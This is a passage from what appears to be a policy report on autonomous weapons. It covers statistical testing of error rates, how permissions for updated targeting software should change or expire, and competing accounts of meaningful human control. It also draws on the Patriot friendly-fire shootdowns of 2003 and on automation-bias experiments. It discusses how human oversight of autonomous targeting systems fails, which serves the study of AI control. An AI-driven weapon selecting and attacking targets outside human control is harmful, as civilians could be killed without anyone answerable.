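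The war in Ukraine has made the problem urgent outside Washington too. In April 2026, the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss it, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*, from Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict (HLS PILAC).

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose testers show an updated weapon 150 civilian vehicles and it correctly ignores them all. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 2%, the chance of 150 correct results in a row would be 0.98 to the 150th power, or about 4.8%. The testers can therefore conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2%.

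If the error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%.

The last column of this table applies each rate to the 60 civilian vehicles in the earlier example of a large search:

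| Clean trials | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of at least one mistake among 60 vehicles at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Over 99% |
| 150 | About 2% | About 70% |
| 300 | About 1% | About 45% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 6% |

The true rate may be far below the upper limit, but testers cannot establish that from the trials alone. One mistake in 150 trials raises the limit to about 3.1%. To get back below 2%, the testers would need 236 trials in total, with no further mistakes.

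The trials also have to be independent. If testers drove ten vehicles past the sensor 15 times each, and the weapon always treated a given vehicle the same way, they would in effect have run only ten trials, and the upper limit would be about 26%. Spreading 150 clean trials evenly over six combinations of light and weather leaves 25 for each, so the upper limit for any one combination is about 11%. A commander planning a launch at night in the rain should ask for the figure for those conditions.

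Testers may have to start the trials again after a software update, because the earlier results are evidence about the old version. Retraining can unintentionally change how the software classifies some objects. Testers can save time by running recorded sensor data from the old trials through the new software. But if engineers used those recordings to train or correct the software, a result without errors is weak evidence of how it will classify vehicles it has not encountered. The old trials may still count if the update changed only navigation and tests confirm that target recognition is unchanged.

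Suppose a unit can run 150 trials a week and receives an update every week. If each update resets the count, the unit can never support a figure much below 2%, however good the weapon is.

Trials on a range are also likely to understate the error rate in battle. Goussac and Liivoja describe many AI systems as brittle, meaning they may perform worse when conditions differ from their training data. Someone may have tampered with that data in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal. Buchan gives the example of an enemy who alters a school bus so that the software misclassifies it as a military transport. In war, the enemy looks for cases the testers missed. The 3/n rule cannot correct for these problems, because it accounts only for chance in the trials.

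The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. Many successful trials in familiar conditions are good evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of robustness.

### How should permissions change or expire?

A fixed yearly review is the easiest mechanism to organise. The White House memorandum requires one for Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's related policies and guidance. Officials then have to reopen texts they might otherwise leave alone for a decade, and can remove limits that are no longer necessary. But a weapon updated weekly will go through about 50 versions between reviews. A yearly cycle suits principles and approval procedures, but it is too slow for deciding which targets a particular munition may hunt.

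Reviews can happen sooner if they are triggered by events such as an update, a move to a new theatre or an incident. Buchan would add a change in the state's legal obligations. Somebody has to notice the event, which is harder when a supplier delivers AI as a service and keeps modifying it. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. But an office in Washington may approve an update that nobody mentions to the unit. To prevent this, orders could name the software version they cover, and the operator's screen should display the version in use.

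The supplier may also change. The Cove cites the termination of Anthropic's US federal contract in February 2026, and the court battle that followed, as an example of this happening while doctrine was still catching up.

Incidents are valuable evidence, but they come late. If a weapon mistakes 0.1% of civilian vehicles for targets, and a force's weapons encounter 100 such vehicles a month, the first mistake will happen after ten months on average, and even then nobody may recognise it as a mistake.

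Permissions tied to tested conditions can prevent some of those mistakes. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Reviewers could turn those results into a checklist, which would be practical because the commander can check the weather and the ground herself. However, the checklist would cover only the conditions testers thought to vary, and most testers would not have thought to include tyres.

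If permission to use a weapon lapses unless someone renews it, the weapon loses its clearance when nobody acts, whereas under an open-ended permission it would stay in use. Expiry dates would be particularly useful for the Pentagon's urgent waivers, which are open-ended. The White House memorandum already sets a one-year limit on its own exceptions, which cover contracts with companies that breach its policies. However, a permission could run out in the middle of a battle, or renewal could become a routine signature. When the permission for a ship's defence gun expires, the gun should revert to the last version that passed its tests, so that the crew are still protected.

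Finally, governments can keep stable principles in national policy and put the details in technical annexes. An annex could list approved software versions, target types and maximum search areas, and officers could revise it in days without reopening the whole policy. But important decisions could then move into documents that few people read. An official who could not get approval to weaken a principle might achieve the same result by changing a number in an annex. One safeguard would be to let any commander tighten a limit immediately but require approval from the authority that set the limit to loosen it.

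None of these mechanisms is enough alone. For the radar-hunting munition, they might work together as follows:

| Event | Effect on the commander's permission |
|---|---|
| An update changes target recognition | It excludes the new version until tests are complete; the old version stays available |
| The unit moves to a new theatre | It shrinks to the settings that match earlier tests |
| The enemy adopts a new decoy | It excludes areas where the decoy is likely until testers have tried it |
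| The weapon attacks a civilian object | It stops for that version until investigators report |
| Nobody renews it within 90 days | It lapses |
| The yearly review takes place | Officials check the maximum limits and approval levels |

The 90 days are only an example. A weapon that changes every week needs a shorter period than one whose software has been stable for years.

### What if the targeting software is the weapon?

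All of these permissions are based on the assumption that the munition selects the target. In their 2026 paper for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that this decision is moving to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would apply the existing definition of an autonomous weapon to any "agent", whether it runs inside a munition or in the software that commands one. Their main example is Delta, the battlefield management software that connects a Ukrainian force with around 400 types of drone. They expect such software to select targets without an operator soon.

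Some lawyers already think in these terms. Buchan regards Israel's whole Iron Dome air-defence system as one weapon, because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a missile to intercepting it. He also counts decision-support systems such as Lavender as "means of warfare", which Article 36 covers even though people make the final decision. In an article summarised in the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021), Klaudia Klonowska stressed that such systems can play a critical role in a long chain of decisions by people and machines. In a later post for the ICRC (2022), she described how legal review had widened to include tools that cause harm indirectly. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the CSIS definition would make more difference there.

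Shared software would upset guidance written weapon by weapon, because one update could change the behaviour of every connected drone overnight without any change to the hardware. Five types of sensor, six munitions and four settings would make 120 combinations. Giving each one 150 clean trials would take 18,000 trials per update, which is hardly realistic.

A better approach would be to write two permissions, one for the software and one for the munition. The first would name the software version, the target types it may select and the sensors it may rely on. The second would cover the munition's range, flight time and explosive effect. The commander would need both and would follow the stricter limit wherever they overlapped.

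The difficulty is deciding which software the directive covers. The CSIS definition includes only software that can select and attack by itself, but the paper adds that any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction" would fall within the directive. That broader wording could include intelligence databases and planning tools. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, its main intelligence and targeting software, a formal programme, while each armed service continues to build its own software on top of it or beside it. Officials would struggle to say which parts of this software belong to the weapon.

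The narrower definition is more workable. Software that can start an attack would go through the full approval process for weapons, while software that only proposes targets would still need testing and a legal review. Just Security recommends a smaller update to the directive's definitions than Bondar and Mande do, but agrees that networks of connected weapons could make it harder to apply rules that focus on one weapon at a time.

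### Do more capable weapons justify looser limits?

Armed forces often don't let weapons do everything they technically can. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, but according to Just Security, human operators still largely piloted them until the final dive. Such restrictions often reflect technical weaknesses, so it is reasonable to relax them as the weaknesses disappear. If guidance never changes, commanders may have to use older and less accurate weapons. CSIS also warns that indefinite caution has a downside, because Russia is learning from every engagement.

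Better performance should lead to wider permission only if it reduces the mistakes that the limit is meant to prevent. A munition that finds 95% of enemy radars is more useful than one that finds 80%, but if engineers achieved this by making it less selective, it would also attack more civilian radars. The commander needs to know its rate of mistaken attacks, measured in the kind of place where she wants more freedom to use it.

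Even a real improvement in accuracy justifies a smaller expansion in a weapon's use than it seems to. If an update halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, the weapon can encounter twice as many civilian vehicles with the same expected number of mistakes. A commander might therefore double both the search area and the duration, but the weapon would then encounter about four times as many vehicles, and the expected number of mistakes would double.

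Some limits have little to do with how well a weapon recognizes targets. A time limit protects people who arrive near a target after launch, and a weapon that identifies every radar correctly could still kill them. No improvement in its error rate would justify a longer search unless the weapon could also detect those people and break off the attack, or the commander had another way to watch the area.

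New capabilities also bring new ways to fail. If engineers modify the munition to target artillery as well as radars, it may mistake farm machinery for guns. Drones that share data can pass one wrong identification to a whole swarm. An update sent to every munition at once can give them all the same fault, so launching several no longer averages out their mistakes.

Forces should therefore widen permissions in small steps. CSIS recommends that they start with training exercises and evaluate performance after each mission as they expand autonomy. A force could enlarge the search area in one step and add a new target type in another, so that investigators would know which change caused any increase in mistakes. The officer near the town could reasonably get a larger search area if trials around towns showed that an update had greatly reduced attacks on civilian radars. But she should not also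 get a longer search if her information about the people near those radars is still reliable for only half an hour.

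## What does meaningful human control require?

Limits of use, tests and expiry dates restrict what the officer near the town may do with her munition, but they don't settle how much human influence an attack needs. A force could follow all these procedures and still let the weapon search so widely that nobody had really decided what it would hit. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known proposal for the minimum influence required. People agree on the phrase far more than on its content, and Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complained that nobody knows what it means in practice.

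### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013, a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's own 2011 doctrine. According to the doctrine, it is "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, and such an attack would be lawful if the controlling system could apply the legal principles properly. Article 36 concluded that the promise needed to be more specific and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

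Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, trace an earlier use of the expression, also about robotic warfare, to 2001 or 2002. But Article 36 brought it into the policy debate, and by May 2014 it was a major theme in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Amoroso and Tamburrini think it caught on because diplomats could understand it without technical knowledge and because it was usefully vague. It also let diplomats set aside the argument about where automation ends and autonomy begins.

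Political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, set out two premises behind the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva talks. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack.

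Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate the second premise with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, so a human fires every shot, but with no idea what it will hit.

The premises rule out two extremes but leave many possibilities between them. Roff and Moyes accept this and treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still have to agree on what kind of control is necessary.

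Article 36 made the first attempt to define meaningful human control in 2013, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the objective, the weapon's effects and the reason for attacking any specific object. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

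The officer with the radar-hunting munition could easily meet the second requirement, because she decides whether to launch it. The first is much harder to meet, because no specific radar has been found when she decides. Article 36 also argued that setting parameters for a weapon's mission cannot be enough by itself, because somebody always sets some.

### Control before, during and after use

Roff and Moyes began with technology in general and asked what gives people more control over it. They identified four elements:

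- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They then applied these elements to three periods. Before a conflict, engineers must design a weapon that people can understand and that fails safely. Since a weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings as well as its software, users also need guidance on where they can use it. During the conflict, the commander weighs what she expects the weapon to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted outcomes, and she must launch it while her information is still relevant. Afterwards, there must be a way to identify who was responsible. People who know in advance that they can be held responsible are likely to take more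 care.

Roff and Moyes's strictest demand is that a person make the legal judgement separately for each attack, at the tactical level. They infer this from Additional Protocol I, which gives the duty to take precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A headquarters running the wider campaign cannot make the judgement for the officer, so she would have to assess the launch near the town herself, even if her superiors had approved the munition in principle. A weapon that carried several munitions would need a new human order before moving from one attack to the next.

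They were less strict about intervention. Another system or process could intervene instead of a person, and "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off at the edge of the search area might be enough.

Roff and Moyes did not say how much predictability or information is enough, because they regard that as a political choice. Their framework is therefore a good guide to what officials should discuss, but two inspectors could apply it to the same munition and reach opposite conclusions.

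### A standard based on existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre instead looked at how people control weapons that already cause little controversy, and asked what these cases had in common. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers for information about it. A pilot sent to bomb a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it. The crew of a ship-defence gun in automatic mode does not approve each shot.

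They concluded that human control is meaningful in all these cases, and that it has three essential components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it effectively, and its operators have proper training.

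No single person needs to know everything. One person may choose a target and another may release the weapon, and each is responsible for their own part. The officer could rely on her intelligence staff's estimate of how many civilians are near the radars, but she should not accept it blindly. She would not need to be able to recall the munition, as long as she understood how it would behave and what its limits were.

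The third component addresses the danger that a weapon that is lawful when it works properly may attack a series of wrong targets when it fails. This danger is greater with autonomous weapons. Good information at launch would not prevent this, so the designers and testers have to deal with it beforehand.

Horowitz and Scharre left open the level at which people must exercise control. A senior commander could exercise it by writing the rules of engagement, a local commander by ordering a particular attack, or engineers by designing the weapon. This is a serious gap for autonomous weapons. A general who approves a month of searches across a whole province may be making an informed, conscious decision, but few supporters of the standard would call that control over the individual attacks.

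### Time to think and a way to stop

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and other academics, asks for much more. Its chair, Noel Sharkey, listed five necessary conditions. According to Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a commander or operator should:

- be fully aware of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
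- be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning;
- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have time to think about the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm might result;
- be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

These conditions are based on psychology. People can reason quickly and automatically, or slowly and deliberately. Automatic reasoning is essential for routine tasks, but people who rely on it tend to ignore ambiguity, accept a computer's suggestions and overlook missing evidence. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until somebody looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. A standard that required only information would not address this problem, because an operator can have the right information on the screen and no time to think about it.

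The officer would need a current view of the area around the town, and a working link to the munition until it struck. If she expected to lose either, she could not launch.

Horowitz and Scharre called an earlier version of these conditions an idealised form of control that has rarely existed in war. They pointed out that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They preferred Article 36's word, "adequate", to "full". They are right that full awareness is an impossible standard, but the comparison with a rock is less convincing for a weapon that searches for two hours, because much more can change before it strikes.

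### Should the level of control vary?

Sharkey also described five levels of control. Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher, both belong to ICRAC and adopted the levels with small changes, but they drew different conclusions about which are acceptable:

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The ideal, with full awareness and time to deliberate | Normal requirement |
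| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Normal requirement |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible for targets planned in advance, or in structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Unacceptable | Possible for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
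| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, in which a person approves every attack, because he thinks automation bias is too strong when someone only has to accept or reject a computer's choice. On this view, keeping a human in the loop for every strike does not guarantee meaningful control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think a single rule for every weapon will be either too strict or too loose. A ban on everything below level 2 would prohibit ship-defence guns that have caused little legal controversy. They would let the level vary, as long as human control always acts as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, makes it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

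They propose "if-then" rules to decide the level of human control. The "if" part would cover the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part would state the level of control required. For example, if a gun attacks only incoming missiles and defends a crewed ship, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it. Flying in search of targets, learning from data and operating in a swarm all make a weapon less predictable, so each would be a reason to require a higher level of control. The officer's munition would probably have to report the radars it found and let her choose which to attack.

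Levels 1 and 2 would apply to any weapon unless states had agreed on an exception. This default is cautious because it would cover new types of weapon that nobody had anticipated. But states have not even agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control", so a navy could wait years for an exception that lets it use a mode that already protects its ships.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also want software to present its information in a form operators can understand, and to explain why it recommends an action or is about to take one. Otherwise, a person who can choose or veto an action might have no basis for deciding.

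### Does the weapon respond to the right reasons?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a more theoretical account, using a theory from the debate about free will. According to this theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is genuinely their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go outside and help someone, yet be unable to do it. He lacks this kind of control because his behaviour does not respond to the reason. The paper extended the theory to cover a person and a machine acting together.

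Their first condition, "tracking", requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on, both in the actual situation and in others that could have arisen. They describe software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave excellent results, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

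A munition could similarly pass its trials because every radar on the range happened to be an enemy radar. The officer wants to attack a radar because it serves the enemy's forces, whereas the munition responds to a signal. She would have to ask how the munition would respond to a civilian radar with a similar signal, and whether there might be one near the town. If it could not tell enemy and civilian radars apart, she could still partly meet the condition by using it only where there are no civilian radars. The philosophers make the same point about self-driving cars, which people could keep under control by giving them separate lanes.

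The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and its possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects.

Requiring the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use is a strict condition. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses well but assume that its commanders are responsible for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that nobody has meaningful control, even though some people in the organisation have the necessary knowledge and others have accepted responsibility. A policy that merely names an accountable official would not reveal this problem.

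Neither condition requires a person to be close to the attack in place or time, and meeting both doesn't guarantee that the attack is right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control over it, and is to blame for that reason. In 2018 the two philosophers thought that robotic weapons that started attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings could not meet the tracking condition, but they left open the possibility that later weapons could.

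The main difficulty is that somebody still has to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the weapon must respond to them. The philosophers acknowledge that people may disagree about both on moral grounds, so their account cannot settle the political argument.

### Control over each attack, or control by planning?

The sharpest disagreement is about whether people need to exercise control after launch. Supporters of the "wider loop" view believe that people can exercise all the control they need while planning the attack, if they choose suitable targets and limits. Others believe that a person must make a new judgement for each attack.

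The two Dutch advisory bodies that recommended meaningful human control in 2015 made the clearest case for exercising it through planning. They argued that a weapon makes no decisions of its own but carries out rules that people have written, in response to what its sensors detect. They concluded that the real decision to use force is the commander's decision to activate the weapon. After the Dutch government accepted this reasoning, members of the GroenLinks party objected in parliament that it was wrong to settle for control in the wider loop.

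Roorda (2015) explained in *NATO's Targeting Process* how such control could work. The process takes a commander from general objectives, through the choice of targets and weapons, to the planning of an attack. Roorda argued that a force following similar steps could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations, as long as people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that control can come from planning, but doubted that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may follow every step without understanding the weapon.

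Merel Ekelhof spoke with more than 50 practitioners and examined what people do in an ordinary air strike. *Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes a pilot who flies an F-16 to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already checked and approved the target.

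The pilot's job is then mostly to fly within range. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot does no legal analysis, gathers no intelligence about the compound, and probably never sees it.

The pilot's position looks uncomfortably like that of the person with the light bulb, although the pilot has been briefed and can expect a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof concludes that, because many people share control at different stages, it makes more sense to ask whether the armed force as a whole controls the critical decisions than whether the pilot has meaningful control.

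Her example is strong evidence against requiring the operator to exercise all the control personally, but weaker evidence for the Dutch view. Between them, the people involved in the F-16 strike knew which building the bomb should hit, where it was and who was likely to be nearby. Those involved in launching the radar-hunting munition would not know which radar it would attack even if they pooled their knowledge, and distributing control among more people cannot supply a judgement that none of them has made.

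Amoroso and Tamburrini raise a similar objection. They think planning may be enough for targets people have already identified, but not for targets a weapon finds along the way. The state still has a duty of care towards civilians after launch, but nobody can act on it. The ICRC also told states in 2019 that the wider loop did not adequately capture the human control that humanitarian law requires.

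Supporters of planning have a practical objection to requiring a human to authorise every attack. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* accepts that this would count as meaningful control, but points out that it would remove much of the benefit of using an autonomous weapon.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as one "attack". Article 36 allows a single attack to involve several target objects, and Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has defined how far apart those objects may be or how long the attack may last. If the officer sent a munition against the radars of one air-defence battery for ten minutes, both sides might call it one attack under her control. If the munition searched a whole district for two hours, the Dutch approach could still allow it with suitable planning, but Roff and Moyes would object that "attack" had been defined too broadly.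 They want the standard partly to prevent such broad definitions.

But a narrower attack does not remove the disagreement entirely. If a bus stops beside the radar five minutes after launch, even under an excellent plan the munition can respond only if the planners foresaw this possibility and the munition can detect the bus. On the wider-loop view, the commander must judge this risk beforehand. Sharkey holds that a commander who cannot react to the bus lacks meaningful control.

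### Is current practice a good guide?

Ekelhof, like Horowitz and Scharre, uses existing practice to test the standard, which would be a mistake if that practice were already poor. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that armed forces have been setting the standard for decades through the weapons they build and use, without openly discussing it.

Bode's main example is air defence. As designers have automated more of the work since the 1960s, operators have become supervisors. They often have little to do until they must suddenly decide within seconds, using a system they may not fully understand. A person is still in or on the loop, but she thinks the quality of that person's control has fallen and that states have come to accept the lower level as normal.

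She sees a similar uncertainty with loitering munitions. The maker of the Kargu-2 disputes that the drone attacked autonomously in Libya, but had earlier advertised it as having both autonomous and manual modes. A government that relied on such descriptions to decide what counted as normal practice could not be sure what it was approving.

Bode based her air-defence findings on five failures in which crews shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. These cases can show how supervision breaks down but not how often it works. Even so, her argument weakens one of Horowitz and Scharre's tests. They considered a definition impractical if it excluded weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. Those weapons may be uncontroversial only because few people have looked closely at what their operators can do.

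American proposals from 2026 still differ on whether planning can be enough for meaningful human control. The US Army War College Press monograph gives less weight to what an operator can do after the weapon is activated, while the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require a way to end an attack.

### Which conditions could someone check?

Despite these differences, most of the accounts agree on five conditions. They express them in general terms, so the right-hand column suggests evidence that an inspector could ask for:

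| Shared condition | Evidence that a force has met it |
|---|---|
| A person deliberately starts the attack | An order with that person's name, the time of the decision, and the approved target type, area and duration |
| That person knows enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings | Before launch, he or she can explain what else could trigger the weapon and who may be nearby, using information that is still current |
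| The weapon is predictable in those surroundings | Test results for the same software version in similar conditions, including how often it attacked the wrong object |
| Its users have suitable training | Exercises in which they recognised the weapon's limits and refused an unsuitable launch |
| Someone answers for the outcome | A named person who accepted responsibility beforehand, and records that allow investigators to reconstruct the attack |

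An inspector could reject a launch if any of this evidence were missing. For instance, an officer who could not explain what her munition would do near a civilian radar would fail the second condition, even if the munition later hit an enemy radar. Sharkey's list does not mention testing or training but is compatible with both.

Five other questions remain in dispute:

- **Can one decision cover several attacks?** Article 36 and Roff and Moyes say no. The Dutch approach allows a commander to approve a type of target within a set area and time.
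- **Must a person be able to stop the weapon?** Sharkey requires this, and Amoroso and Tamburrini keep at least a human veto. Roff and Moyes would accept intervention by another system. Horowitz and Scharre do not require a way to abort an attack after launch.
- **How much must the commander know?** Sharkey asks for full awareness of the target area, while Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre ask for adequate or sufficient information.
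- **Is approving a computer's choice enough?** Sharkey thinks not. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it in limited cases, and Horowitz and Scharre would accept it if the person made an informed decision.
- **Must one person have both the understanding and the responsibility?** Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say yes, whereas Ekelhof and Horowitz and Scharre accept that several people may share the work.

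The first two questions matter most for a munition that nobody can contact after launch. An officer could meet all five shared conditions and have meaningful control under the Dutch approach, but Sharkey would still tell her not to launch.

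## Does human control prevent mistakes, and what does it cost in combat?

Those who want someone to be able to stop every attack assume that this person will usually recognise a mistake in time. Their opponents assume that waiting for a person will lose battles, or lives on their own side. There is some evidence on both points. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, an American air-defence system whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003, killing three airmen.

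### Two Patriot shootdowns

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns. He recalled in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another.

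On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as a missile coming straight at them, of a type that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found. The crew had obeyed their rules of engagement, but a good deal had gone wrong before the Tornado appeared on the screen:

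- Programmers had based the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile on many types from around the world. It was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. They also lacked one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used.
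- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but ordering units to hold their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that they were in automatic mode, and the first available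 launcher fired. The interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, described the event differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), CENTCOM's investigators found that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile. Their matching reports made all three more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

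The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. In Hawley's account, the human check failed because an officer misunderstood the machine, whereas in CENTCOM's, people approved the machine's mistake. If the same interference caused false readings on both batteries' radars, the second report added almost no independent evidence.

### Why didn't the crews catch the errors?

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. The Army drilled crews in routines when they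 needed practice in judgement, and put inexperienced people in key posts. Its own board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

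Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also came to doubt that training could solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) focuses more on how armed forces buy software. If developers hear from operators only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and the controls are often confusing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service.

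That is slightly too pessimistic, because after 2003 the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the computer's identifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer.

The mix of aircraft and missiles in the sky also mattered. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. It judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war.

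Even so, an operator had reasons to believe the computer. American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. The computer had identified ten of them as ballistic missiles, and nine of those identifications were correct. It had identified the other as an anti-radiation missile, but that target was the Tornado. The numbers are tiny, but they show that a general instruction to trust the system was flawed, because crews needed to know which of its identifications to trust.

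### Do people notice when the computer is wrong?

Experiments can test this more directly because researchers know when the advice is wrong. Sharkey cites a study by the engineer Mary Cummings of an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who had to approve or reject it became significantly less accurate.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers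 randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. A moderate amount of knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer to AI.

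These figures are only a rough measure of automation bias, because they include people who rightly changed a wrong answer after good advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them would have been sensible to defer to a well-tested adviser.

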